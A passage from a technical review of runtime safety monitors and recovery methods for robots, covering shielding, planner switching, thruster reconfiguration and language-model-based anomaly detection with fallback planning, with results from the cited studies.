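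The monitor will then intervene more often, but total interference may still fall. Forty detours add up to 240, compared with 300 for ten stops. Some of the extra detours will also avoid harm that the monitor would otherwise have risked.

A gentle recovery may be less reliable, though. Suppose the detour works only 70% of the time and the system cannot stop afterwards. The detour's expected cost is then 6 + 300p, where p is the probability of harm, compared with 30 for the stop. The system should carry on when p is below about 0.9%, take the detour between 0.9% and 8%, and stop above 8%. This rule needs two thresholds, and setting them for a monitor with several recoveries requires an estimate of how well each one works.

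Banerjee and colleagues' shield does not weigh these drawbacks, because it treats each state as either recoverable or not. A learned trigger could weigh them, but the one for the parachute handles only recoveries that end the flight. *DUGM-R* (2026) combines a learned trigger with a learned recovery policy that returns control to the main policy, for a simulated logistics robot in a clinic. It first trains the main policy and a risk estimator, then freezes both while training the recovery policy to reduce the estimated risk. If the main policy succeeds or crashes after regaining control, the result counts towards the reward for the recovery policy's last action, which discourages handing control back too early.

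### Waiting longer and assuming less

Shields can also interfere less by intervening later. A car that can no longer stop before a junction may still be safe if it keeps going and clears the junction. Model predictive shielding would reject driving on, because it tests whether the recovery would work after a single step. A newer method, gatekeeper, simulates running the main controller for many lengths of time before switching to the recovery, and lets the controller continue if any of these simulations is safe.

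*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) proves that gatekeeper lets the main controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. It also compares the two in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through, moving faster than the robot. The only refuge on the way to the goal is a pocket in the side wall. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal, and the main controller was active 55.3% of the time. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then reached the goal, and the main controller was active 87.5% of the time. On a simulated highway, the main controller was active 67.5% of the time with model predictive shielding and 100% with gatekeeper.

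These are averages over only five trials per scenario. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated up to ten seconds of the main controller followed by twelve seconds of recovery. Forecasts that long are reasonable for an obstacle that repeats the same movement, but much less so for a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues also note that every method of this kind depends on a good recovery controller and an accurate model.

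Predictive shields, including the dynamic version, require a representation of the safe states, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025). Other recent methods need less information in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the perfect model with one learned from data, which also estimates its own uncertainty. Engineers must still provide a simple recovery controller and a set of states in which it is safe. *RECREG* (2026) trains the recovery policy alongside the task policy and uses it to estimate the states from which the system is likely to stay safe. Engineers have less to specify, but the shield acts on estimates that may be wrong, particularly early in training.

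### Choosing which recoveries to practise

A robot that can fail in many ways does not have time to practise every recovery equally well. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer, 2022) uses metareasoning to divide practice time among the recoveries. The meta-level manages the robot's training but not its execution of the task.

Their robot arm opens a door with three skills it was given: grasping the handle, turning it and pulling the door. It often misses the handle or slips, because its estimate of the handle's position is typically off by about 2 cm in each direction. The researchers ran the skills 1,000 times in simulation, collected 1,400 failure states and sorted them into six groups. From each group, the arm could try to return to the starting point of any of the three skills or try to get the door open directly, which makes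 24 possible recoveries. They limited practice to 150 rounds of about two minutes each, or five hours in total.

After each round, the meta-level uses recent progress to estimate optimistically how much one more round would improve each recovery. It then picks the recovery whose estimated improvement would most increase the expected value of the robot's situation after a failure. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that all successful recoveries are equally valuable.

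| Recovery | Share of failures | Success now | Optimistic success after another round | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the handle: grasp again | 60% | 80% | 82% | 1.2 points |
| Slipped off: grasp again | 40% | 30% | 45% | 6 points |
| Slipped off: go straight to pulling | 40% | 10% | 20% | None |

The robot should practise grasping again after a slip, although slips are the less common failure. Practising the last recovery gains nothing in the next round, because grasping again would still be the better response to a slip. Because the method looks only one round ahead, it can neglect a recovery that would become the best one after five rounds.

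In simulation, the learned recoveries raised the success rate from 71% to 92.4%. The best hand-written strategy, returning to the previous step, achieved 75.5%. Retrying the failed step achieved 66.9%, which was worse than running the three skills without any checks. On a real arm, success on the training handle rose from 15 in 20 attempts to 18 in 20. On four unfamiliar handles it rose from 27 in 40 to 34 in 40, and on a full-sized door from 3 in 10 to 5 in 10. The researchers helped the real arm by giving it the handle's exact position after the first skill.

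These gains mostly show how much learned recoveries help, since most of the alternatives involved no learning. To measure the effect of metareasoning alone, Vats and colleagues compared it with practising every recovery equally in five simulated trials. Metareasoning reached a better result in all five. In three of them, it matched the best result from equal practice with only 70% of the practice, saving about an hour.

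### From recovering to avoiding the failure

The door-opening method estimates in advance from which states each skill will work, and a poor estimate leads to poor recoveries. *RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step. Its recovery policy can make small movements or hand control to any of the robot's existing controllers, and it receives a reward only if the task then succeeds. It therefore learns how to recover, when to return control and which controller to return it to. For example, a robot with a box slipping from its grip learned to straighten the box by pressing it against the wall of a shelf. The policies also worked on a real arm without further training. The method relies on a hand-designed failure detector to stop the robot before recovery becomes impossible.

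A recovery can also come too late to help. If a robot finds that a drawer is closed only when it is already holding the object that belongs inside, it has to put the object down before it can open the drawer. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot turn its recoveries into concepts for its planner. After learning to pull a drawer open, the robot also learns to recognise whether a drawer is open and which actions need it to be open. The planner can then have the robot open the drawer before picking up the object.

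This made a large difference on tasks that combined familiar problems in new ways. In the first stage of a simulated drawer task, RecoveryChaining succeeded on 68% of tasks like those in training but only 1% of new ones, while the new method succeeded on 95% and 96% respectively. On a transport task with icy and muddy doorways, RecoveryChaining succeeded on 0% of new tasks and the new method on 76%. However, the learned concepts may need retraining as the robot learns new skills. In a block-stacking task with obstructions, new skills led to situations that the robot's older concepts misclassified, and success on new tasks fell from 84% to 47% when those concepts weren't retrained. Li and colleagues still assume that the robot can detect its failures, and a person has to choose training tasks that cause them.

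*Recova* (2026) assigns some of this work to an AI agent, which developed 24 recovery skills in digital twins (detailed simulations) of four real robot tasks. The researchers also present 16 episodes from two simulation benchmarks that fail without recovery and succeed with it from the same starting point. They chose these episodes to cover a variety of recoveries, so the examples show what the skills can do but not how often they work.

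### Hazards missing from the simulator

A robot cannot learn in simulation to recover from a hazard that the simulator leaves out, and testing in the same simulator will not reveal the gap. In Lazarus and colleagues' simulation, for example, the parachute adds drag only in the vertical direction, so the model omits the wind's pull on the canopy. A real drone descending at 5 m/s from 60 m would be in the air for 12 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind could carry it almost 100 m sideways. Opening the parachute might well take the drone outside the geofence. A monitor trained in this simulator would overestimate how well the parachute works, most of all in strong winds, when the monitor is most likely to deploy it.

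Planning a better recovery does not help if the plan and the safety test use the same faulty model, as they do in dynamic model predictive shielding. If the model omits a patch of ice, the planner may steer across it, and the test will classify the plan as safe. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models of the world, recommends a separate check on each command. To work, that check also needs trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene, and a response faster than the hazard. On the ice, a wheel-slip sensor could supply evidence independent of the planner's model, but only after the wheels had started to slip.

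Varying the training conditions can make a robot less dependent on details of the simulator, but engineers have to know what to vary. The door-opening robot practised with errors in the handle's position and coped well with handles of other shapes. It did worst on the full-sized door, whose smooth, cylindrical handle slipped from its grip. Vats and colleagues proposed combining simulated failures with real ones. That is practical for a robot arm that loses its grip on a door handle, since it can try again. For a drone or a car, engineers would have to learn mostly from near misses and cases where the monitor intervened in time.

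## Robots that change their own planner or configuration

If a robot's planner led it into an unsafe state, the robot may return to that state after recovering. Some designs therefore let the meta-level replace the planner or reconfigure the robot to work without a broken part. The meta-level must then monitor the robot's own software and components as well as its surroundings.

Researchers at the University of Maryland built a meta-level of this kind for a simulated Warthog, a wheeled ground robot running the US Army Research Laboratory's autonomy software. The robot's global planner computes a route to the goal, and its local planner computes the movements to follow it. Both depend on a costmap, a grid of where obstacles seem to be. Planning often failed because the costmap was incomplete, or because a planner avoided unexplored space too much or treated it as open too readily. In one simulation,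 the robot drove into a tree and got stuck because the costmap did not show the tree as solid.

### Detecting that planning has failed

The planners' error messages were a poor signal of whether a robot was stuck. In the 2024 thesis *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, Sidney Molnar describes robots that kept moving towards the goal while the messages indicated that they were stuck, and robots that stood still while the messages indicated progress. The monitor also missed some messages because the software published so many.

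Molnar therefore measured the robot's movement instead. One type of monitor records a checkpoint and requires the robot to be at least a distance R from it after a time Δt, where

R = p · v_max · Δt.

Here v_max is the robot's top speed and p is a fraction that Molnar varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The monitor checks every 5 seconds for up to 30 seconds. With a top speed of 2 m/s (an illustrative figure) and p = 0.2, the robot must be 2 m from the checkpoint after 5 seconds and 12 m from it after 30. If it falls short, the meta-level intervenes. Once it is more than 12 m away, its current position becomes the new checkpoint. A robot that drives back and forth in front of a building fails this test even though it keeps moving.

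The other type uses a fixed distance, a quarter of the average distance between waypoints. The robot had 30 seconds to cover 26 m on one of Molnar's two courses and 11 m on the other.

Neither type checks the direction of travel, so a robot driving quickly away from its goal passes. A test that did check direction could wrongly fail a robot that has to move away from the goal to get around a building.

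### Replacing the planner

When the monitor triggers, the meta-level shuts down both planners, reverses the robot for two seconds (about 2 m), and starts a new pair of planners, which resume the task from the robot's new position. The order of these steps matters because, in an earlier version, the old plan was still in place after the robot reversed, and the robot drove back to where it had been stuck.

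Molnar tested three ways to choose the new pair: moving down a ranking, alternating between two pairs, and restarting the same pair. A robot can also keep its planner and change the planner's parameters. Molnar cites a method by Lipschitz and colleagues that searches a coarser graph of possible routes when planning takes too long, and a finer one when the planner finds no route. This tuning requires expert knowledge of each planner, whereas the Maryland meta-level can treat the planners as black boxes.

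Switching planners can help if the old one explored too little, but the new planner still uses the same costmap. If a tree is missing from that map, the new planner may also steer the robot into it. Reversing may then help more than switching, if it gives the sensors a better view.

### When switching helped and when it hurt

Molnar, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported in *Using Metareasoning on a Mobile Ground Robot to Recover from Path Planning* that, in simulation, switching planners reduced the frequency of failures and the time needed to complete a mission.

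Gopal (2023), in *Learning Metareasoning Policies for Motion Planning*, tested the same type of robot on eight small obstacle layouts, including a forest-like grid of obstacles and two alleyways. One layout had no route to the goal, so the highest possible success rate was 87.5%. In the first set of tests, obstacles appeared close to the robot. In the second, the robot could map them as it approached.

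| Method | Success, obstacles appear nearby | Success, obstacles mapped on approach |
|---|---|---|
| No metareasoning | 43% | 52% |
| Back away and restart the same planners | 47% | 55% |
| Start with a simple planner, switch to a thorough one | 60% | 67.5% |
| Neural network chooses the planners | Not tested | 65% |

The first two rows average over all eight planner pairs, including some that did very badly. The third row uses only two pairs, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out the bad ones. Comparing the third row with the best single pair would show how much the switching itself contributed.

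Every five seconds, the neural network uses a camera image and the robot's position relative to the goal to choose a pair. On two new layouts it succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 50% for the fixed switch. If Gopal ran each layout five times, as in the main tests, the difference is one run.

Recovery also took time. When obstacles appeared nearby, successful missions took longer with either rule-based method than without metareasoning. In the alleyways, the simple planner drove the robot into a corner, and the thorough planner then had to find a way out. With obstacles mapped in advance, the rule-based methods took about as long as the ordinary planners, and the neural network was faster. Gopal had expected metareasoning to reduce the load on the robot's computer, but repeated restarts increased it.

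Molnar's later tests used two longer courses, one through a village and one that continued into a forest. The robot had two minutes to reach each waypoint, and every method had 30 runs on each course. The table shows how the six planner pairs performed without metareasoning. Each name gives the global planner first, then the local planner.

| Planner pair | Waypoints reached, village | Waypoints reached, forest | Average time between waypoints |
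|---|---|---|---|
| EASL-MPPI | 82.5% | 97.4% | 55.0 s |
| EASL-NLOPT | 87.5% | 68.3% | 37.6 s |
| GLS-NLOPT | 57.5% | 84.6% | 37.7 s |
| SBPL-NLOPT | 75.8% | 50.0% | 45.9 s |
| SBPL-MPPI | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.5 s |
| GLS-MPPI | 25.0% | 72.1% | 52.2 s |

No pair finished more than two-thirds of its runs on the village course, and two finished none. EASL-MPPI finished more than 83% of its runs on the forest course.

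Molnar judged each method by how far from the goal the robot ended up. One version of the meta-level started with EASL-MPPI and moved down a ranking based on waypoints reached. With this version, the robot ended significantly further from the goal than with EASL-MPPI alone in five of the eleven monitor settings on the village course and seven on the forest course. Molnar reported no setting in which it ended significantly closer.

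The effect of switching between GLS-MPPI and EASL-MPPI depended on which one the robot started with. When it started with GLS-MPPI, the weaker pair, all nine settings of the first monitor improved on GLS-MPPI alone in the village. When it started with EASL-MPPI and switched to GLS-MPPI, it did worse than EASL-MPPI alone in 19 of 22 comparisons across the two courses. At the 5% significance level Molnar used, chance would produce only about one such result.

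Another version ranked the pairs by speed and used only the five fastest. This excluded EASL-MPPI, the most reliable pair, because it was the slowest. The ranking was also misleading because it counted only the waypoints a robot had reached. GLS-MPPI had the shortest average time in the village, 49 seconds, although it typically got no further than the first of four waypoints.

An accurate overall ranking of planners can still lead to bad switches. Suppose a planner triggers the monitor on 20% of runs, would recover without help in half of those, and succeeds on all the others, for an overall success rate of 90%. If a replacement succeeds from 30% of the places where the monitor triggers, switching lowers the overall rate to 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 86%. If it succeeds from 70% of them, switching raises the rate to 94%. The meta-level therefore needs an estimate of the replacement's success rate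 from those places, which an average over whole courses does not provide.

In Molnar's tests, results were generally worse when there were more interventions. The interventions may not have caused the failures, since a robot that is already performing badly also triggers the monitor more often. With the first type of monitor, the second intervention restarted the current planners instead of switching to the next pair. This software behaviour is unexplained and further complicates the comparison.

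### Reconfiguring around a broken thruster

In *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy*, Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues (2021) used simulation to test a meta-level that has a model of how the robot's parts work together. The robot is the UX-1, a sphere half a metre across for exploring flooded mines. With this model, it can respond more specifically than the Maryland design, whose meta-level doesn't diagnose why the robot is stuck.

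The model lists functions, such as moving forwards, and several designs for each one. It also records which components each design needs and how well the design performs. Four of the robot's eight thrusters move it forwards and backwards, and the other four move it up and down. For each direction, one design uses all four thrusters, and four others each leave out a different one.

When a diagnostic message reports a broken thruster, a reasoning program applies three rules. It marks every design that needs the thruster as unavailable. If the current design is one of these, the program marks it as failed, and then marks the current objective as failed. The meta-level then selects the best available design. If a forward thruster breaks while the robot is descending, nothing changes until the robot next needs to move forwards, so the recovery does not interfere with the descent.

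The new design has to keep the robot balanced. Normally the robot has two forward thrusters on each side, each with a weight of 0.5. If one breaks, the other one on that side keeps its weight of 0.5, and the two on the opposite side drop to 0.25 each. Both sides then push equally, with half the normal total force.

The researchers compared this with switching off the matching thruster on the other side. The test mission was to descend a shaft, enter a tunnel and return, which took 70.2 seconds with no fault.

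| Fault and response | Time to respond | Mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward thruster, matching thruster off | 0.91 s | 203.2 s |
| Forward thruster, meta-level | 1.81 s | 168.7 s |
| Vertical thruster, matching thruster off | 0.72 s | 113.1 s |
| Vertical thruster, meta-level | 1.09 s | 88.3 s |

The meta-level responded more slowly but shortened the mission by 17% and 22%. A robot could combine the two methods by switching off the matching thruster immediately, then applying the better design once the reasoning program finds it. This would matter most in a narrow tunnel, where an extra second of unbalanced thrust might push the robot into a wall.

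Aguado and colleagues triggered the faults themselves, so the tests did not measure how reliably the robot would detect a real one. The model also has no design for two broken thrusters in the same direction. The program then only reports that no design is available, so a robot deep in a mine would need another fallback.

### Changing the plan and the software together

With its forward thruster broken, the UX-1 took 2.4 times as long to finish its mission. If its battery had lasted only two minutes, the robot would have been stranded even though the new configuration worked as intended, so it would have needed a shorter mission as well.

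*Runtime Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Autonomous Robots with Metaplan* (Zwanepol, Rezende Silva and Hernández Corbato, 2023) combines the type of model used in the UX-1 with a task planner. Each action requires one or more functions, and the planner may include an action only if a suitable design is available for those functions. When a design becomes available or unavailable, or the current one fails, Metaplan computes a new sequence of actions and a configuration for each action.

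In one test, a ground robot drives through a network of corridors, and its depth camera fails just before a corridor with obstacles. That corridor requires a localisation method with a safety rating of at least 0.8. The two methods that use the depth camera are rated 1.0 and 0.9, but the best of the others is rated only 0.7. Metaplan switches to a laser-based method rated 0.4 and takes a different route, where that rating is enough. The robot needs both changes because its original method depends on the broken camera and none of the methods that still work is safe enough for the obstacle corridor.

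In the other test, an underwater robot inspecting a pipeline suddenly loses much of its battery charge. Metaplan reduces its speed and sends it to recharge before it continues. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 units of charge remain, the charger is 20 m away and the rest of the inspection is 40 m long. The robot uses 2 units per metre at high speed and 1 at low speed. Continuing the inspection at low speed would take 40 units, and so would going to the charger at high speed. The robot has enough charge only if it both slows down and goes to the charger, which takes 20 units.

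The ground robot test simulated only the choice of plans and configurations, while the underwater test used a fuller simulation. Zwanepol and colleagues left the study of planning time in more complex situations to future work. Unlike the Maryland meta-level, Metaplan makes safety a condition for choosing an action, but it relies on ratings that engineers enter in advance. If a rating is too high, Metaplan may choose a dangerous route.

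### Failure to make progress and danger

A robot may be safe or about to crash whether it is stuck or making good progress. The table shows how a monitor like Molnar's would respond in four situations.

| Situation | Danger | Response of a progress monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving across firm, open ground | Low | None |
| Waiting for a person to leave a doorway | Low while the robot waits | Reverse and switch planners |
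| Stopped on a railway crossing | High | Reverse and switch planners, perhaps too late |
| Driving fast towards an unmapped ditch | High | None |

If the ditch is 10 m away and the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot will reach it after five seconds, just as the monitor makes its first check and measures the fastest possible progress. In the doorway, the recovery could create a danger, because the robot reverses for a fixed time and the new planner might be less cautious around people. Molnar notes that the thesis does not directly address safety, and its main measure, the final distance from the goal, would not reveal a near miss.

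If planning fails while a robot is moving fast, the robot may have no safe path to follow. *A GP-based Robust Motion Planning Framework for Agile Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Mohammad, Higgins and Bezzo, 2024) tries to predict these failures with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. When the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the robot uses the same model to find a safe state from which it can continue towards the goal.

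Planner switching could serve as safety recovery only if a monitor estimated the danger ahead and the switch finished before the danger arrived. The robot would also need a recovery controller, like those in aircraft, to keep it safe while it has no planner, because standing still is not always safe. NTNU ARL, a Norwegian robotics laboratory, places safeguards close to the motors in its software for flying robots. A safety filter adjusts acceleration commands before they reach the autopilot, and a separate selector can override the planned trajectory. These safeguards could stay active while a meta-level replaced the planner above them.

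The meta-level should also check that a new planner or configuration is safe in the current situation before switching to it. Gopal trained a neural network on the "best" planners for each layout, which he chose by mission time, computer load and temperature. A planner that steered the robot very close to obstacles could have scored well on all three.

Two projects from 2026 improve the choice between ways of reasoning. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna train a meta-level to choose between a fast, reactive policy and a slower planner, based on uncertainty about the reactive policy. As that policy learns from the planner and improves, the meta-level uses it more often, whereas Molnar's fixed rankings would become outdated. Budd and colleagues' agent, which learns when, where and how to think, outperformed several simpler methods in two families of test problems. Both approaches could help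 a robot use its planning time well, but a reactive policy can be confident even when it is steering the robot towards a ditch that was never in its training.

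## Robots that look for hazards their models leave out

Most of the monitors described so far check for dangers that an engineer has listed, such as steep slopes or approaching ground. To detect a hazard that nobody has listed, such as a ditch missing from the map, a robot needs a more general warning sign. Researchers have mainly used signs that the robot's perception is likely to be wrong and signs that a scene is unlike anything the robot has handled safely before.

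### Predicting where perception will fail

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), Rabiee, Basich and colleagues trained a robot to predict which errors in its vision would make it fail. Engineers list the classes of failure but don't have to list the causes, such as blank walls and reflective surfaces, which are far more numerous. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task, while a non-catastrophic one, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, needs outside help.

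The robot estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. In training, it sometimes also had a depth camera that measured the true distances, so it could label its own errors without human help. In a method called introspective perception, a neural network learned from these labels to predict where in an image the estimate would be wrong. Two more networks then learned which of these errors lead to failure, using the much rarer cases where a person had to intervene. For example, a wrong distance to a wall ahead can cause a collision, but the same error on the ceiling is harmless.

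The robot updates the probability of failure for each stretch of its map and plans around the risky ones. Rabiee and colleagues compared this robot with a planner that counts past failures on each stretch, so it must fail somewhere before it can avoid that place. In an unfamiliar simulated city, their robot completed 97 of 100 tasks and the counting planner 83. Of 78 avoidable failures, their robot had 3 and the counting planner 17. On one floor of a real building, their robot completed all 20 tasks and the counting planner 16.

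The networks correctly predicted more than 70% of failures in each class. Most of their errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples, so the training data, which replaces the engineers' list, also has gaps. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) also estimates how reliable perception is in each region of an image. When no path looks safe, its vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

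### Comparing a scene with past experience

A robot can perceive a scene accurately and still respond to it wrongly. For example, a self-driving car should not obey switched-off traffic lights being carried on a truck, even though the lights are real. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor for hazards of this kind, which depend on what a scene means. A fast detector flags unusual scenes, and a slower language model then assesses whether they matter.

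The fast detector starts from a short text that describes the robot's task and the objects in view. A language model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector compares this embedding e with the stored embeddings eᵢ of scenes that the robot has handled safely. The simplest anomaly score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ)

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The score is high when even the closest match is poor. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers scored each safe scene against all the others and usually took the 95th percentile. If 95% of safe scenes have a match of at least 0.80, for example, a new scene whose best match is 0.72 triggers an alarm.

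Computing an embedding is much faster than generating an answer, and a small model can do it. In a set of 18,400 text scenarios for an air taxi, a detector using embeddings from MPNet, a model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% of scenes correctly as normal or anomalous. GPT-4 scored 75% when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step, partly because it had no record of what the aircraft had encountered before. The detector's record covered almost every normal concept in the data, which would be hard to achieve with a real robot's log.

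The researchers also used simulated driving scenes in which the anomalies were either stop signs pictured on billboards or trucks carrying traffic lights. In the table, CLIP computes embeddings directly from images, and GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, MPNet | 69% | 5% |
| Text embeddings, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
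| Image embeddings, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Mistral, on unfamiliar routes | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP, on unfamiliar routes | 99% | 57% |

For the last two rows, the detector's record excluded every route with an anomaly. CLIP then raised an alarm on more than half of the ordinary scenes, probably because new streets look different even when nothing important has changed. Text descriptions leave out much of this visual detail, so Mistral's false alarms rose less.

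The text results also depend on a correct list of objects. With the object detector's actual output, Mistral's accuracy was only about 70%. The detector was trained on real photographs, and it often labelled simulated stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", the correct label for the billboards.

### Judging whether an anomaly matters

When the fast detector raises an alarm, a language model receives the scene description and a list of fallbacks, which are recovery actions engineers have prepared in advance. The model either lets the robot continue or selects a fallback. For example, an air taxi should divert for an approaching fighter jet but not for an airliner on a known flight path.

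In the air taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it chose a fallback for only 65% of the dangerous ones. GPT-3.5 with reasoning chose a fallback for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones.

With the two stages in series, the robot intervenes needlessly less often but misses more dangers. Suppose the detector flags 95% of dangerous scenes and 5% of safe ones, and the language model then selects a fallback for 89% of the flagged dangerous scenes and 10% of the flagged safe ones. If their errors are independent, the robot intervenes in about 85% of dangerous scenes and 0.5% of safe ones. Compared with using the detector alone, needless interventions fall from 5% to 0.5% of safe scenes, while missed dangers rise from 5% to about 15% of dangerous scenes.

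These language models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably judge anomalies better. Delay remains a problem, though. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, still points to the time and computing resources that such models need.

### Reserving room for the answer

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot control models, points out that the time a robot spends on diagnosis can itself cause a collision. A robot moving at 5 m/s travels 10 m during a 2-second diagnosis. If it can then brake at 5 m/s², it needs another 5² / (2 × 5) = 2.5 m to stop, so it must have 12.5 m of free space when the alarm sounds. With only 8 m, it would hit the obstacle after 1.6 seconds, before the diagnosis was finished.

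The table converts Sinha and colleagues' average measured times into distances at the same speed. The first two methods ran on the drone's onboard computer, and the other two on remote servers.

| Step | Average time | Distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects and computing an MPNet embedding | 0.053 s | 0.3 m |
| Computing a Mistral embedding | 0.32 s | 1.6 m |
| Judgement by GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 15.5 m |
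| Judgement by GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 94 m |

GPT-4 was more accurate, but the researchers used GPT-3.5 on their real drone because GPT-4's judgements could arrive too late to act on.

Slowing down after the alarm reduces the space the robot needs. If the robot brakes gently at 2 m/s² while it waits, it covers 6 m in the 2 seconds and slows to 1 m/s. It can then stop within another 0.1 m, for a total of 6.1 m. If the anomaly turns out to be harmless and the robot speeds up again at the same rate, it loses only 1.6 seconds.

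### Keeping several fallbacks within reach

Stopping is not always one of the options, and the robot does not know which fallback the language model will select. Sinha and colleagues' controller therefore plans a normal path and several fallback paths at every step. It minimises the cost of the normal path, subject to three conditions:

- Every fallback path i ends in its recovery region Rᵢ within T steps.
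- The normal path and all the fallback paths begin with the same command.
- The fallback paths share all their commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model should take.

The shared first command lets the robot make progress without giving up the fallbacks it has selected. The shared K steps let it start to recover before it knows where to go. If one fallback is a field to the left and the other a car park to the right, a drone might respond to an alarm by slowing down and descending between them, then turn only when it learns which one to use. The controller shortens K and T as time passes, so the robot cannot keep postponing the recovery.

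Sinha and colleagues proved that if at least one fallback is reachable at the start, at least one always will be. They also proved that the robot never violates its physical constraints and reaches the selected recovery region within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof requires each recovery region to be a safe set, such as the states in which a drone has landed. It also assumes an exact model of the robot's motion and an answer from the language model within K steps. It doesn't guarantee that any reachable fallback is suitable, so the language model may have no good choice, for example if the only roof within reach is on fire.

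In 500 simulated drone flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time and the language model needed 1.5 seconds to respond. A controller that planned no fallbacks until the answer arrived reached the selected region in 15% of flights. One that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay reached it in 23%, because the options available at the alarm had often disappeared by the time the answer came. The full method succeeded every time, as the theorem predicts when the simulator matches the model. The 23% result is more informative because it shows that having a fallback at the moment of the alarm is not enough.

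They then tested a real drone that had to land on a red box. With ordinary clutter on the ground, it landed normally. When another drone occupied the red box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, but the drone only slowed down until the language model cleared it to land. These few demonstrations, all at speeds below 1 m/s, covered both needless and necessary alarms.

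For these flights, the researchers timed 500 trial queries and set K at 4.3 seconds, which 5% of queries should exceed. They saw no late answers during the flights, but at that rate the chance of at least one over 20 alarms would be about 64%. They left the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

Frequent alarms would be a problem even if the language model answered correctly. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of normal scenes. At ten observations a second, this would average one false alarm every two seconds if the observations were independent, and a robot that waits three seconds for each answer would spend much of its time waiting. Successive observations are usually similar, so false alarms would cluster in practice, but even a low-interference response needs a low false-alarm rate.

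### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

The system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) moves most of the slow work ahead of the alarm. It also finds its own fallback locations, whereas the 2024 drone had a fixed set. Engineers provide a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, marks suitable roofs in the camera image. Another model lists about ten general kinds of failure, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

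The system then uses embeddings to measure how close a description is to each kind of failure. It calibrates a distance threshold for each kind so that nearly all descriptions from safe operation are farther away than the threshold. In an example with invented numbers, "ladder" might be 0.5 from "worker injury", "person" 0.45, and "person on a ladder" 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the combination even though each part is safe by itself.

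After an alarm, the planner looks for a path whose worst hazard is as small as possible, much like the severity-first rule on the planetary rover. If it finds no safe path to one roof, it tries another. The table shows the average times for a small drone.

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible landing places | In advance | 5.8 s |
| Listing kinds of failure | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
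| Calibrating the thresholds | In advance | 3.9 to 5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Checking a description for hazards | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Planning a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

At 5 m/s, the drone would still travel about 6.5 m during the remaining delay of about 1.3 seconds. A landing place stored in advance may also be out of date. The quick hazard check can reject a roof where people have since appeared, but only if the drone's sensors can detect them.

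Ganai and colleagues tested the hazard check on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The best version recognised 82% of hazardous descriptions and 98% of safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which judged each description directly, recognised 100% of the hazardous ones and 70% of the safe ones. Ganai and colleagues' method has the higher average of the two rates, 90% against 85%, but it missed more hazards. If a miss carries a penalty of 1000 and an intervention a penalty of 20, o4-mini would have the lower expected penalty wherever more than about 3% of places are hazardous, ignoring its longer delay.

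The results also depended heavily on the embedding model. Voyage AI's model had the best average on synthetic boat scenes, at 97%, but reached only 73% on the construction site, where Qwen2 was best. Engineers would have to choose a model before knowing which hazards the robot will meet.

In simulated flights over a city, the system produced safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods, and it also worked on a real drone. However, it treats each hazard as a fixed circle to avoid and does not yet account for moving obstacles or wind. It relies on a separate monitor to detect hazards, so better fallbacks do not help when the monitor misses one.

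Slow vehicles have more time to deliberate after an alarm. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, adapted the fast and slow stages to a harbour vessel. After an alert, a vision-language model either keeps the vessel in place or chooses one of several short paths across open water that the system has drawn on the camera image. The model can take into account, for example, a flag that means divers are in the water, which a system that considers only obstacle positions would miss.

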